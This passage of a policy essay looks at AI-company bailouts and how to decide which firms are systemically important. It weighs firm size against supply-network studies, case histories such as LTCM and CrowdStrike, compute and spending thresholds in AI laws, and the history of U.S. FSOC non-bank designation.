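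In October, House Democrats proposed a text (House of Representatives, 2026) that opposes emergency loans, guarantees and injections of public money for insolvent AI firms and for financial firms that lent to them. Under it, AI companies would go through ordinary bankruptcy, and public help would go to workers and others harmed by a crash. Some conservatives agree. Horowitz warns in *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem* that officials who call a company indispensable will later feel bound to save it.

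Lenders have little reason to rely on such promises. The House resolution would not be binding, and a later Congress could repeal a binding law. Suppose an industry's collapse would cost the public £40 billion and a rescue would cost £6 billion. A government that had promised never to pay for a rescue would be strongly tempted to do so when collapse was imminent, and lenders can foresee that. In 2008 the House voted down the bank rescue on 29 September and passed a revised version on 3 October, after share prices had plunged.

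Officials can also help a company without paying it. In *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout* (November 2026), Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer call a bill that would make data centres easier to build a "covert" bailout. They borrow the term from the law professor Cheryl Block, who applied it to help through looser rules, tax relief or protection from competition. The label is too broad if it covers any law that lowers an industry's costs, since most tax breaks would then be bailouts. It fits better where officials relax a rule because a particular firm is in trouble.

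The case of Nvidia's chief executive also shows that a government hardly needs a formal list of important companies to intervene in one. Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November 2026 after admitting an affair with a woman whom American officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump had lobbied it directly. Nvidia's market value rose by nearly $1 trillion the day he was reinstated. According to Common Dreams' *‘Too Big to Fail’?* (2026), the former labour secretary Robert Reich said that Nvidia had "officially been deemed too big to fail".

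"Bailout" is a loose word for this, because Nvidia was highly profitable and received no public money. Still, a president had intervened in a company that no regulator had designated, with its share price at stake. Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang’s bail-out will not be the AI boom’s last* reports that the cost of insuring AI-related bonds kept rising after Huang's return, so lenders apparently did not take the intervention as a promise to cover the industry's debts.

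### Becoming indispensable on purpose

If the government protects companies it cannot do without, companies have a reason to become indispensable. The Hindustan Times column applies this to executives, who can make themselves safer by keeping big deals dependent on personal friendships and never training a successor.

Leicht's *How To Grow Too Big To Fail* applies it to companies, starting with the East India Company. By the 1770s the company had growing debts in London and was mismanaging Bengal. Its collapse would have ruined investors and weakened Britain's trade and administration in India, so the government kept it in business with subsidies and protective laws.

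Anton Leicht thinks that OpenAI stands to gain more from looking too big to fail than from an actual bailout, which might not win back investors' trust. The impression helps the company argue for data-centre permits and favourable copyright rules, and it reassures nervous lenders. It rests partly on the stock market's dependence on AI and partly on OpenAI's deals with other companies and foreign governments, which would have reason to lobby for its survival. Senator Elizabeth Warren suspected such a deliberate strategy. She pointed out that OpenAI had asked the White House for loan guarantees and access to tax credits days before Friar's remark, according to Quartz.

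Leicht doubts that the strategy would work. Governments rescued American carmakers largely because they employed many voters in Michigan, whereas OpenAI has few employees and most of them live in California. Other companies could use its data centres. A crash would undermine the claim that AI was too valuable to lose. He thinks Friar's remark hurt OpenAI because it forced the White House to deny something investors had been free to assume. He also warns against treating every request for government support as a bailout in disguise, since some of it would help the whole industry.

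Warren's suspicion is hard to prove, because successful companies also sign up important customers. Regulators can still influence whether a company profits more from being easy or hard to replace. In the earlier example, an expected rescue was worth £90 million a year. If designation cost the company £50 million a year in extra duties but did not affect the discount, the company would still gain £40 million a year by tying hospitals into contracts they could not easily leave. If designation also removed the discount, those contracts would cost it £50 million a year, and it might prefer to help customers keep a second supplier.

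Bank surcharges give the largest banks an incentive to shrink, but it has not been very strong. The Financial Stability Board found that a few very large banks still dominated most banking systems.

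## Whether size already measures systemic importance

A surcharge that falls as a bank shrinks rests on the idea that smaller firms do less damage when they fail. If that were always true, supervisors could judge a firm's importance from its accounts, without considering substitutes or integration. A well-known theorem in economics suggests that this is almost possible.

In 1978 the economist Charles Hulten showed that, in an efficient economy, a small change in one firm's productivity changes total output in proportion to the firm's sales. Bhattathiripad and Veetil (2026), in *Reconstructing Large-Scale Production Networks*, explain why. Suppose a country produces £100 billion a year and its steelmaker sells £2 billion. If the steelmaker becomes 1% less productive, the country loses about 1% of £2 billion, or £20 million. It hardly matters who buys the steel, because customers have already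 chosen the cheapest mix of steel, aluminium and other materials. Small changes to that mix cost them almost nothing extra, so the loss is almost entirely the higher cost of the steel.

The theorem covers small changes, and a company's failure is a large one. A carmaker can get by with 1% less steel, but it cannot build a car without steel.

Suppose an economy has three firms. A valve maker sells £1 million of valves a year to a pump maker, which sells £29 million of pumps to a boiler maker, which sells £70 million of boilers to households. If the valve maker closes and the pump maker can immediately import valves that fit, the economy loses £1 million of its £100 million in sales, or 1%, as the valve maker's size would suggest. If nobody else makes the valves, pump production stops, then boiler production, and the economy loses all £100 million.

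Closing the boiler maker would do the same damage as closing the valve maker, because nobody else buys pumps or valves. The valve, pump and boiler makers account for 1%, 29% and 70% of sales, yet closing any one of them would stop the whole economy. The valve maker would become unimportant again if the pump maker kept six months of valves in stock and a rival could start making valves within four months.

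### Closing 91,595 Hungarian firms one at a time

Finding out how often real economies work like this requires records of who sells to whom, which most countries don't keep. Hungary has them because its firms report to the tax office how much value added tax (VAT) passes between them and each trading partner. *Quantifying firm-level economic systemic risk from nation-wide supply networks* (Diem, Borsos and colleagues, 2021) uses anonymised reports to map the trade among 91,595 firms in 2017. It includes only pairs of firms that traded at least twice, 90 or more days apart, which were just over half of all pairs but accounted for 93% of the trade.

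They then closed each firm in turn in a computer model and followed the damage through the network:

1. The closed firm stops buying and selling.
2. Its customers cut production. A tyre maker that loses half its rubber can make only half as many tyres, because rubber is an essential input. If it loses its consultants, its output falls only by their share of its spending.
3. The model shrinks the customers' losses if the closed firm had a small share of its industry, on the assumption that competitors can fill most of the gap.
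4. Its suppliers lose a customer and cut production in proportion.
5. The customers' customers and the suppliers' suppliers cut production in turn, until the changes become negligible.

The third step makes a large difference. Suppose a supplier with 10% of its market provides half of a factory's steel, and the supplier's output falls by a fifth. If the factory could not replace any of the lost steel, it would lose 10% of its output (half of a fifth). The model multiplies this by the supplier's market share, which gives a loss of 1%.

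A firm's score is the share of the network's output that would stop if it closed. Thirty-two firms scored about 23% each. Scores then fall steeply, with only 165 firms above 1% and the median firm below 0.0002%.

The 32 firms have nearly the same score for the same reason as the valve, pump and boiler makers. About two thirds of them need one another's products, so closing any one stops them all. The rest are mostly small firms that supply this core with something essential. The group includes energy companies, makers of chemicals, electronics and vehicles, and firms that repair machinery, but data protection rules kept Diem and colleagues from naming any of them. The largest firm trades about 10,000 times as much as the smallest.

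For most firms, though, size predicted the score well. It explained about 90% of the variation in score (R² = 0.90, with both on a logarithmic scale). This is the best evidence for judging firms by size, but it has two weaknesses.

Diem and colleagues measured size as a firm's recorded trade with other Hungarian firms, which a regulator could know only if it already had the network data. When they used revenue, which appears in any company's accounts, the R² fell to 0.55, even though they also took account of market share and industry. A typical estimate of systemic importance was wrong by a factor of about four using revenue, compared with about two using recorded trade. Revenue is a poorer guide because a firm that imports its materials and exports its products can be very large without many other Hungarian firms depending on it.

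The other weakness is that the correlation mostly describes firms that nobody would think of regulating. An official could use it to infer that a bakery with 50 staff matters more than one with five. But the decisions concern the largest firms, and for those, size is a poor guide to whether a firm belongs among the 32.

### How much depends on replaceable inputs

Diem and colleagues ran the model under several assumptions about which inputs firms can do without. In the journal version (Diem, Borsos and colleagues, 2022), they also tested what happens if competitors never replace a closed supplier's output.

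| Assumption | Firms in the top group | Output that each would stop |
|---|---|---|
| Physical goods are essential to firms that make things, services are not (main version) | 32 | 23% |
| Every input is essential to firms that make things | 47 | 23% |
| Every input is essential to every firm | 66 | 42% |
| No input is essential to any firm | None | – |
| Main version, but competitors never fill the gap | 743 | 30% |

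If no input is essential, the group disappears. Only two firms would then each stop more than 5% of output if they failed, and none would stop more than 10%. Economists who think size is enough are therefore right about an economy where customers can easily do without any one product. How closely a real economy resembles that one depends on how easily customers can replace one product with another, which company accounts do not show.

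The model judges how replaceable a supplier is by its market share, which is a crude measure. The European industry classification would put Meridian, the Michigan company whose fire stopped Ford's pickup production, under "casting of light metals", along with many aluminium foundries. Few of those foundries could have cast Meridian's magnesium parts, but its modest market share would make its products look easy to replace.

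Other assumptions push the scores up. Firms in the model hold no inventory, find no new suppliers and cannot turn to imports, whereas Ford resumed building pickups about a week after stopping. Diem and colleagues advise using the scores to rank firms, not to forecast lost output. A firm with €500,000 of trade seems unlikely to stop a quarter of a country's production for long.

A firm can also gain or lose importance quickly. Of the 32 firms in the top group in 2016, only 20 were still there a year later. A small firm can join by becoming the only supplier of something a member needs, and leave when that member finds a second supplier. For such a firm, the cheapest remedy is a second supplier, which requires no public control.

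### Evidence from other countries

Where tax records are missing, phone records can partly replace them. Reisch, Heiler and colleagues used anonymised call records from a mobile operator in an unnamed medium-sized European country in *Monitoring supply networks from mobile phone data for estimating the systemic risk* (2022). They assumed two firms traded if their phones were in contact for more than 30 seconds a day on average. In a survey of actual suppliers and customers, about 70% of such pairs did trade. They used national statistics to guess which firm was the seller, and the firms' assets to guess how much it sold.

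With the same model, they found 65 firms that would each stop roughly 21% of output or more if it failed. Firms' ranking by size closely matched their ranking by score, with a rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 would mean an identical order. Yet the largest of the 65 firms was more than 10,000 times the size of the smallest. Because the two research teams overlapped, this supports the Hungarian result less than an independent study with a different model would.

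Reisch and colleagues also tested how well their method identifies the riskiest firms. They took the Hungarian network, where they knew the true scores, and kept only the data that a phone company with a third of the market would have seen. Only about a third of the firms that then appeared to be in the riskiest 0.1% belonged there. Such partial data can show that a small group of critical firms exists, but a regulator who used them to list those firms would get most of the names wrong.

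Partial data can also make the whole economy look too fragile. Bhattathiripad and Veetil built an artificial network of 6.5 million American firms and 340 million trading links from two kinds of public statistics: how much each industry buys from every other, and how many firms of each size it contains. They simulated firm closures in this network, then did so again after deleting every link worth less than 1% of the buyer's spending. Many real datasets lack these small links because they record only a firm's main suppliers. Among the riskiest 0.1% of firms, the average loss rose from 0.09% of national output to 0.17%. The small suppliers had served as backups, and without them the main suppliers looked harder to replace.

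The Hungarian records have a similar gap, since they omit trade between two firms when the tax on it is less than about €3,000 a year. Diem and colleagues adjusted for the missing trade, but 23% is probably still too high. The American figures may be too low. Bhattathiripad and Veetil had no data on which firms actually traded with each other, so they spread each firm's purchases across its suppliers as evenly as the statistics allowed, which gives most firms plenty of backup suppliers.

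Sales were also a weak guide to the damage a firm could cause in the artificial network. Bhattathiripad and Veetil used the formula that best converted a firm's sales into an estimate of its damage. When inputs were fairly easy to replace, the worst estimate for a single firm was still wrong by about half of the largest loss any firm could cause. When inputs were impossible to replace, the worst error was 87% of that loss, and some small firms did great damage because their customers could not buy essential inputs elsewhere.

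The assumption about how replaceable inputs are matters even more in small countries. In the artificial network for Finland, the riskiest 0.1% of firms would each stop about 1% of output on average if most inputs were replaceable, and 98% if none were. Real economies lie in between, and that range is too wide to take any single figure from these models literally.

Scores for single firms also miss some dangers that arise when firms fail together. Fialkowski, Havlin and Thurner (2026), in *Catastrophic disruption cascades driven by the nonlinearity of systemic risk*, used tax records from Ecuador to simulate closing firms in pairs. In the network around the country's shellfish industry, closing the largest cargo handler, which had a third of its market, stopped 6.5% of output. Closing the fifth largest, with about 5% of the market, stopped 0.2%. Closing both stopped 35%, because each became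 much harder to replace once the other had gone. Closing the two largest stopped only 6.7%.

Fialkowski and colleagues picked two million pairs of firms at random from the whole economy. Only 0.14% of the pairs would do more than four times as much damage by closing together as by closing separately. But a flood or a war can close both firms in such a pair on the same day if they are neighbours, and neither firm would appear on a list based on size or on single failures.

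### A hedge fund and a software update

All these studies simulate failures, but two real events, one in finance and one in software, show that a fairly small company can have far-reaching effects.

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was an American hedge fund with fewer than 200 employees. It began 1998 with about $4.7 billion of capital, had borrowed enough to hold roughly $125 billion of assets, and had derivative contracts with a face value of more than $1 trillion. After Russia defaulted on some of its debt in August, markets moved against most of the fund's bets, and within weeks it had lost nearly all its capital. On 23 September the Federal Reserve Bank of New York brought the fund's main trading partners together, and 14 banks and securities firms agreed to put in $3.6 billion, without any government money, in return for 90% of the fund.

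Officials feared that if LTCM defaulted, its trading partners would all sell the same assets at once in markets that were already falling. Nobody can be sure this would have caused a crisis, because the rescue prevented the default. Whether LTCM was large depends on the measure. It had far less capital and far fewer staff than a large bank, but comparable assets. A size test based on total exposures, like the one in the Basel score for banks, would have identified LTCM if the test had covered hedge funds, while a test based on capital would not have.

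CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, is harder to identify as systemically important by any measure of size. On 19 July 2024 it released a faulty update to its security software that made Windows machines crash. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed appointments and operations. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines had crashed, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The insurer Parametrix estimated the direct losses of the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion.

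CrowdStrike's revenue in its previous financial year was about $3.1 billion. Toys "R" Us sold about $11.5 billion of goods a year worldwide before its bankruptcy, and shoppers replaced it within months. CrowdStrike was important because of its customers, since airlines, banks and hospitals buy more security software than households do.

The network model would probably have missed CrowdStrike as well. Its main version assumes that firms can keep working without software, and all 32 firms in the Hungarian top group make, build or repair physical things. This is a serious gap if the method is applied to cloud providers or AI developers.

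The company also never stopped trading. If it had closed that morning, most customers would have kept working with somewhat weaker protection while they looked for another supplier. The damage came from how the company operated, so a model of what happens when a firm stops supplying its customers cannot measure it.

### What a regulator would need to know

Size is a fair first screen because it is easy to measure and correctly excludes most of the tens of thousands of firms whose failure would hurt few outsiders. It is a poor way to find the few firms whose failure would hurt many, because some of them are small and some large firms are easy to replace. To find them, a regulator would need several kinds of information that company accounts do not contain.

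Tax offices in countries with VAT may already hold much of the data on who supplies whom. The United States is the only member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, without such a tax, so American officials would need another source. The artificial American network cannot fill that gap, because its firms are statistical inventions that a regulator cannot inspect. The Hungarian records also cover only domestic trade, while many of the most serious dependencies are on foreign suppliers, as carmakers found with Nexperia's chips.

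Regulators would need to know which inputs customers cannot do without, and for how long. *ESRIcascade.jl* (Devetak and Klimek, 2026) describes software that includes a table, based on an industry survey, of which of 616 industries supply essential inputs to which others. Using this table is better than treating all services as optional, but it cannot show that only one factory makes a particular part. To learn that, regulators would have to ask the customers, as European supervisors ask financial firms about their technology suppliers. They would also need to know how much stock customers hold and how much spare capacity the supplier's rivals have.

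The standard score doesn't account for what the lost output is for, so it gives the same weight to £1 million of lost perfume sales and £1 million of lost insulin sales. Devetak and Klimek's program can count lost jobs instead of lost sales, and a health ministry could use the same feature to count lost hospital treatment.

According to *Supply chain network rewiring dynamics at the firm level* (2026), firms constantly add and drop trading partners, so a two-year-old list of systemically important firms may name the wrong companies. Devetak and Klimek cut the time to score 100,000 firms from 16 hours to seven minutes, so computing time is no longer an obstacle to updating the list.

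A regulator without tax records could start by asking the 200 largest firms, along with hospitals and power companies, to name the suppliers they could not replace within a month. Ford, for example, could have named Meridian. The regulator could then ask those suppliers the same question. If each of the 200 firms named ten suppliers, the regulator would have at most 2,000 names to check from them, and firms that appeared on many lists would deserve a closer look.

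The regulator would have to ask about more than how hard a supplier is to replace. If it had asked an airline in early 2024 which suppliers the airline could not do without for a month, the airline might well have left out its security software. The airline would have been more likely to mention CrowdStrike if the regulator had also asked which suppliers could shut down its computers by mistake.

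## Fixed thresholds or a moving one

Any list of important firms goes out of date as customers change suppliers and rivals grow. A government can set a numerical threshold in law and apply it to every firm, or it can reassess each firm as circumstances change.

The main advantage of a numerical threshold is that a company can check it against its own records. Suppose a law covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A start-up that plans to spend $300 million knows it is exempt, and so do its investors. If the law instead covered any developer "important to the economy", the start-up would have to guess whether an official would consider it important in three years' time. In July 2026 the hedge fund Bridgewater's investment chiefs warned clients that AI regulation could disrupt spending on the technology simply by making investors less sure of their long-term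 returns, according to CNA's *Government engagement with AI creates more uncertainty for investors, Bridgewater CIOs warn*.

A numerical threshold also limits what officials can do. An official who wants to punish a company cannot change what it spent last year, but can usually find a reason to call it important. If the company goes to court, a judge can settle a dispute about spending by reading the accounts, but a dispute about what would happen if the company collapsed depends on rival forecasts. In 2026 American officials restricted two developers' models without publishing their tests or limits, so outsiders could not check the decisions against them.

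The drawback of a fixed threshold is that companies can aim to stay just under it. A developer that had planned a training run 5% over a legal threshold could trim it slightly, end up with nearly the same model, and avoid the obligations.

### Counting arithmetic operations

Most laws on frontier AI set their threshold by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Scholars were proposing such thresholds by 2023, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024). President Biden's 2023 executive order used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Most American state bills still take that figure as their reference point, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS.

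In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) explain that supporters of the threshold of 10²⁶ operations chose it as a rough way to catch the generation of models after GPT-4. Nobody had shown that models become dangerous at that level.

The EU's AI Act sets its threshold ten times lower than the American one. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and requires the developer to evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. By the estimates that CSIS used, three models were above the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations in May 2026, and about eighteen were above the EU's.

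European officials can also look past compute. The European Commission may designate a model below the line, and Annex XIII of the Act lists what it should consider:

- the number of parameters, the training data and the training compute
- the kinds of input and output the model handles, such as text or images
- its results on tests of capability, including how independently it can act
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once 10,000 businesses there are registered users
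- the number of registered end users

The last two come closer to integration than anything in the American laws, but registration is a poor measure of dependence. Ten thousand firms that use a model to polish their emails would lose little if it vanished, while 20 hospitals that use it to allocate intensive-care beds might lose a great deal.

The Act also lets a developer above the compute threshold argue that its model poses no systemic risk. A developer whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months, if it has new reasons.

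California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, is more rigid. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had more than $500 million of revenue in the previous year. New York's RAISE Act now uses the same test. Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, a year earlier, partly because a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security" about smaller ones, a weakness that SB 53 shares.

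Under an earlier version of SB 53, if the attorney general found that smaller developers might create a catastrophic risk, he would have had to send the legislature a proposal for managing it. Lawmakers dropped that clause. The final law requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can change them.

A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would give an official more freedom to raise thresholds. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026, and its duties depend on the developer's size, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), an announcement by Obernolte's office. It too starts from 10²⁶ operations. A developer is "large" if, over the previous three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue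 and spent at least $1 billion on AI development, according to the bill-tracking site PolicyRisk. A new Under Secretary of Commerce could raise these thresholds by rule, according to *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary from Trahan's office.

Even this power alarmed some people. In *AI #179 Part 2*, the blogger thezvi describes an early critic who decided that the bill was awful because "the regulator could move the thresholds". Thezvi finds this unreasonable, since a law that could never restrict anyone could not prevent a catastrophe. But a power to increase the thresholds can only exempt more developers, so it would not help if dangerous models began to need less compute.

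### When training gets cheaper

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and in many cases considerably fewer. Some of these models advanced the frontier of what AI can do. A post in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that the figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first. A law that relied only on a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would have missed these models, although they were far more capable than GPT-4.

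It might still have covered the largest ones. Kaplan's statement applies only to "most" models, and Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the same post, pointed out that Mythos and Fable, the two models that the US government restricted in June, could have used more. Anthropic has not said which models were above the threshold.

Lowering the threshold would help for a while. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third every year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ next year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ the year after. A threshold of 10²⁵ would cover it for about two years longer than a threshold of 10²⁶. If the compute needed fell to a sixth every year, the lower threshold would cover it for only about 15 months longer.

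Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) recommended a training-compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs. The company had supported 10²⁶ in SB 53 as a starting point, according to its co-founder Sam McCandlish in a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*). McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most rivals, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently.

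David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, objects that a lower threshold could cover much of Silicon Valley and hurt start-ups, according to iXBT's *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики* (2026). The objection is fair for a threshold that counts only compute. As computing gets cheaper, ordinary firms will be able to afford training runs that only a few companies can pay for now. The same threshold can therefore miss a dangerous model and still cover a harmless company. The June framework addresses the second problem by covering only developers that also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

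Compute is also becoming harder to measure. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether developers should count the operations they use to generate artificial training data, or those used in training runs that fail and have to be restarted. If two states answered differently, the same model could be covered in one and exempt in the other. Some models also perform better when, after training, they use more computing power to work through each question. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model released in 2024, beat many larger ones at coding, although it almost certainly used too little training compute to count under SB 1047.

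Other technical numbers have similar problems. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested in November 2026 that developers pace themselves by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan replied with figures that IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reproduces. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and scored 137 on an index of capabilities. Its o3 had a worse loss, 0.902, but scored 149 because OpenAI had improved it greatly in the later stages of training. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, although o3 was more capable. Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including tests of the finished model, outside auditors who work inside the company, and tracking of how much AI speeds up AI research.

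An alternative is to regulate models based on what they can do. Anthropic suggests that such a test may eventually make sense, and it would deal with harmful operation more directly than any count of customers or computers. But Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if a law applied only after someone discovered a dangerous ability, developers would have a reason not to look for one. Even if the government did the testing, officials would need a simple rule for deciding which models to test.

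### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating companies. Their sample law covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development last year, or plans to this year. They expect this threshold to need changing much less often than a compute threshold, because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models. The law would also cover dangers that do not come from any one model, such as a poorly guarded research secret or a saboteur on the staff.

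The proposal fixes most of the problems with using compute, but it measures size, which is a weak guide to the consequences of failure. The Carnegie test would cover a developer that spends $2 billion a year on models hardly anybody uses, but not one that spends $600 million on a model that runs half a country's ambulance dispatch. This matters less for Ball and Ramakrishnan's purpose, because they want the law mainly to help the public learn about dangers at the frontier. To test for systemic importance, the proposal would also need to take customers into account.

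Greg Jensen, one of Bridgewater's three investment chiefs, suggested a different threshold in September 2026. He would treat any company that controls more than 5% of the AI computing power in the United States or the world like a systemically important bank, with extra supervision. He would also consider a cap on one company's computing power, as some financial markets limit the size of a trader's position. His remarks appear in 杨's *算力已成不可或缺的基础资源*, a report on a Chinese financial news site.

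A threshold set as a share of the world's total, unlike a fixed quantity, rises as the industry grows. At most 19 companies can each hold more than 5%, so the rule could never cover hundreds of firms. But a company can also fall below the threshold without changing anything. If it holds 6% and everyone else doubles their capacity while it adds none, its share falls to about 3%, even if the same hospitals still depend on its data centres.

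The idea fits companies that rent out computing power better than it fits developers. Jensen's rule would cover the few data-centre owners that customers would depend on if models became interchangeable. It would also cover a company that used 6% of the world's AI chips to recommend videos, even though its failure would not stop any critical service.

| Rule or proposal | What brings a developer in | How the line can move |
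|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations, or designation under Annex XIII | The Commission can designate smaller models and amend the threshold |
| SB 53 (California) | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million of revenue | New law, after a yearly review |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties depend on revenue and spending | An official could increase the thresholds by rule |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | 10²⁵ operations, and $500 million of AI revenue or $1 billion of research | An agency would review the criteria every year |
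| Ball and Ramakrishnan | $1 billion a year of AI research | Lawmakers or regulators, not very often |
| Greg Jensen | Over 5% of US or world AI compute | Adjusts as total compute grows |

### A score that can fall as well as rise

None of these tests measures how many critical services would stop if a developer failed, or how quickly those services could switch suppliers. A test that did would produce different results for the same firm as its customers and rivals changed.

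As an illustration with invented numbers, let a firm's score be the share of critical services that would stop if it failed, multiplied by the fraction of those services that could not replace it before people came to serious harm. Serious harm might come within minutes if an ambulance dispatcher stopped working, and after a month if a payroll office did.

| Stage | Critical services that stop | Fraction not replaced in time | Score |
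|---|---|---|---|
| New developer with few important customers | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| Widely integrated, few good rivals | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Even more widely used, but a commodity | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

At the second stage, a failure would leave a fifth of all critical services without a supplier. At the third stage, more services use the firm than ever, but nearly all of them could switch, so a failure would leave only 3% without a supplier. A test based on revenue or number of customers would probably rank the firm as most important at the third stage, even though the harm from its failure would be 85% lower than at the second.

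The fall depends on rivals having spare capacity. If they had room for only half of the stranded customers, the third score would be 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, higher than the second. Supervisors would therefore have to test how much work rivals could take on at short notice, perhaps by making some customers practise switching on the same day.

A score near the threshold causes another problem. Suppose supervisors designate any firm that scores above 0.10, and one firm scores 0.11, 0.09, 0.11 and 0.09 in successive years. It would gain or lose its designation every year, although its importance had hardly changed. Each time it was designated again, it would have to rebuild the systems and rehire the staff that the extra duties require. Its customers would find it hard to keep track of whether it was being supervised.

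Separate levels for entry and exit prevent this. If firms enter above 0.10 but leave only below 0.05, the same firm enters in the first year and stays. The firm in the illustration would enter at the second stage and leave at the third. The gap should be wider than the likely error in the score. If supervisors can misjudge a score by a fifth in either direction, a firm with a steady true score of 0.10 could appear anywhere between 0.08 and 0.12, so with an exit level of 0.09 it could still enter and leave through error alone.

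Using two levels would be somewhat unfair to firms that score between them. A firm that has fallen from 0.2 to 0.07 would still carry every duty, while a rival that has risen to 0.07 would carry none. Supervisors could soften this by reducing the duties in steps as a firm's score falls. They would also need a way to act between annual reviews, because a popular model can spread through an industry in a few months.

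A fixed rule can produce a result that changes over time. The Basel formula for banks stays the same from year to year, while a bank's result changes with its business. DORA also relies partly on published percentages. A formula of this kind keeps much of the predictability of a fixed number, though not all, because a developer knows its own spending but not its rivals' spare capacity. Supervisors could help by sending each company a provisional score a year before any duties begin.

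The score would not detect harmful operation, so a capability test would still have to run alongside it.

### The American record with non-banks

The United States has tried a moving threshold that relies mostly on officials' judgment, and few of the changes to it followed changes in risk. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a committee of financial regulators led by the Treasury Secretary. The Council can designate a financial company that is not a bank for supervision by the Federal Reserve if the company's distress could threaten the country's financial stability. It must review each designation every year.

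The Council's first guidance, in 2012, used fixed thresholds as a first screen. A company got a closer look if it had at least $50 billion of assets and crossed one of five other lines, such as $20 billion of debt. The Council then decided case by case. In 2013 and 2014 it designated four companies: the insurers AIG, Prudential and MetLife, and GE Capital, the finance arm of General Electric. None is still designated, as Sullivan & Cromwell's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Proposes Changes to Nonbank SIFI Designation Guidance* (2026) explains.

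GE Capital lost its designation by shrinking. In 2015 General Electric decided to sell most of the business. By June 2016 GE Capital had cut its assets by more than half, relied much less on short-term borrowing, and no longer lent to American consumers or small businesses. The Council withdrew the designation under President Obama, who had also been in office when it was made. A moving threshold is supposed to release a company from extra duties in this way, once its failure would do less harm. It is hard to tell how much the designation contributed to the shrinking, because General Electric also wanted to return to making industrial equipment.

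MetLife went to court instead, and in *MetLife v. FSOC* (2016) federal judge Rosemary Collyer threw out the designation for three main reasons. The Council had announced in 2012 that it would consider how vulnerable a company was to distress, but did not do so for MetLife. It had assumed, without properly estimating the losses, that MetLife's collapse would badly damage other firms. It had refused to consider what designation would cost the company.

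The ruling weakens the claim that judges can only check numbers, because Collyer could hold the Council to its own published method. But she did not decide whether MetLife's failure would harm the economy, the question designation depends on. The government appealed, then dropped the appeal in 2018, after Donald Trump became president.

Both sides of the dispute over vulnerability have a case. The Basel score deliberately ignores how likely a bank is to fail, whereas the MetLife ruling and the later 2019 guidance made the Council consider it. Suppose a company's failure would cost outsiders $10 billion, and designation would halve the chance of failure at a cost of $20 million a year. If that chance is 1% a year, designation prevents $50 million of expected damage a year and is worth it. At 0.1%, it prevents only $5 million and is not. But nobody estimates small chances well. AIG still had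 a double-A credit rating a few months before the government rescued it in September 2008.

The Council voted to end AIG's designation in 2017 and Prudential's in 2018, both under Trump. AIG's release partly reflected a change in risk. Janet Yellen, whom Obama had appointed to lead the Federal Reserve, supported it because AIG had wound down much of its riskiest business. Prudential's release is harder to explain by a change in risk, since the company had more assets then than when it was designated. The Council relied mainly on a new analysis of what Prudential's collapse would do.

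### Whether the line followed the risk or the government

The Council's rules have changed with every change of party in the White House since 2017.

| Guidance | President | Where the Council starts | Costs against benefits | Likelihood of distress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Obama | Individual companies | Not required | Disputed in the MetLife case |
| 2019 | Trump | Risky activities across the market | Required | Required |
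| 2023 | Biden | No fixed order | Not required | Not required |
| March 2026 (proposal) | Trump | Risky activities across the market | Required | Required |

The Council voted unanimously for the latest proposal on 25 March 2026 and invited comments until 14 May. Under the proposal, it would designate a company only if regulators could not deal with the risk by changing the rules for an activity. The company's distress would have to threaten "severe damage" to the broader economy, whereas the 2023 wording requires only that events could "substantially impair" the financial system's support for the economy. The Council would also have to consider the effect on economic growth, and would count the loss of any "too big to fail" discount as a benefit of designation. Before a full investigation, the company and its regulators would normally get 180 days to fix the problem, which might produce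 the kind of change GE Capital made, but without a designation.

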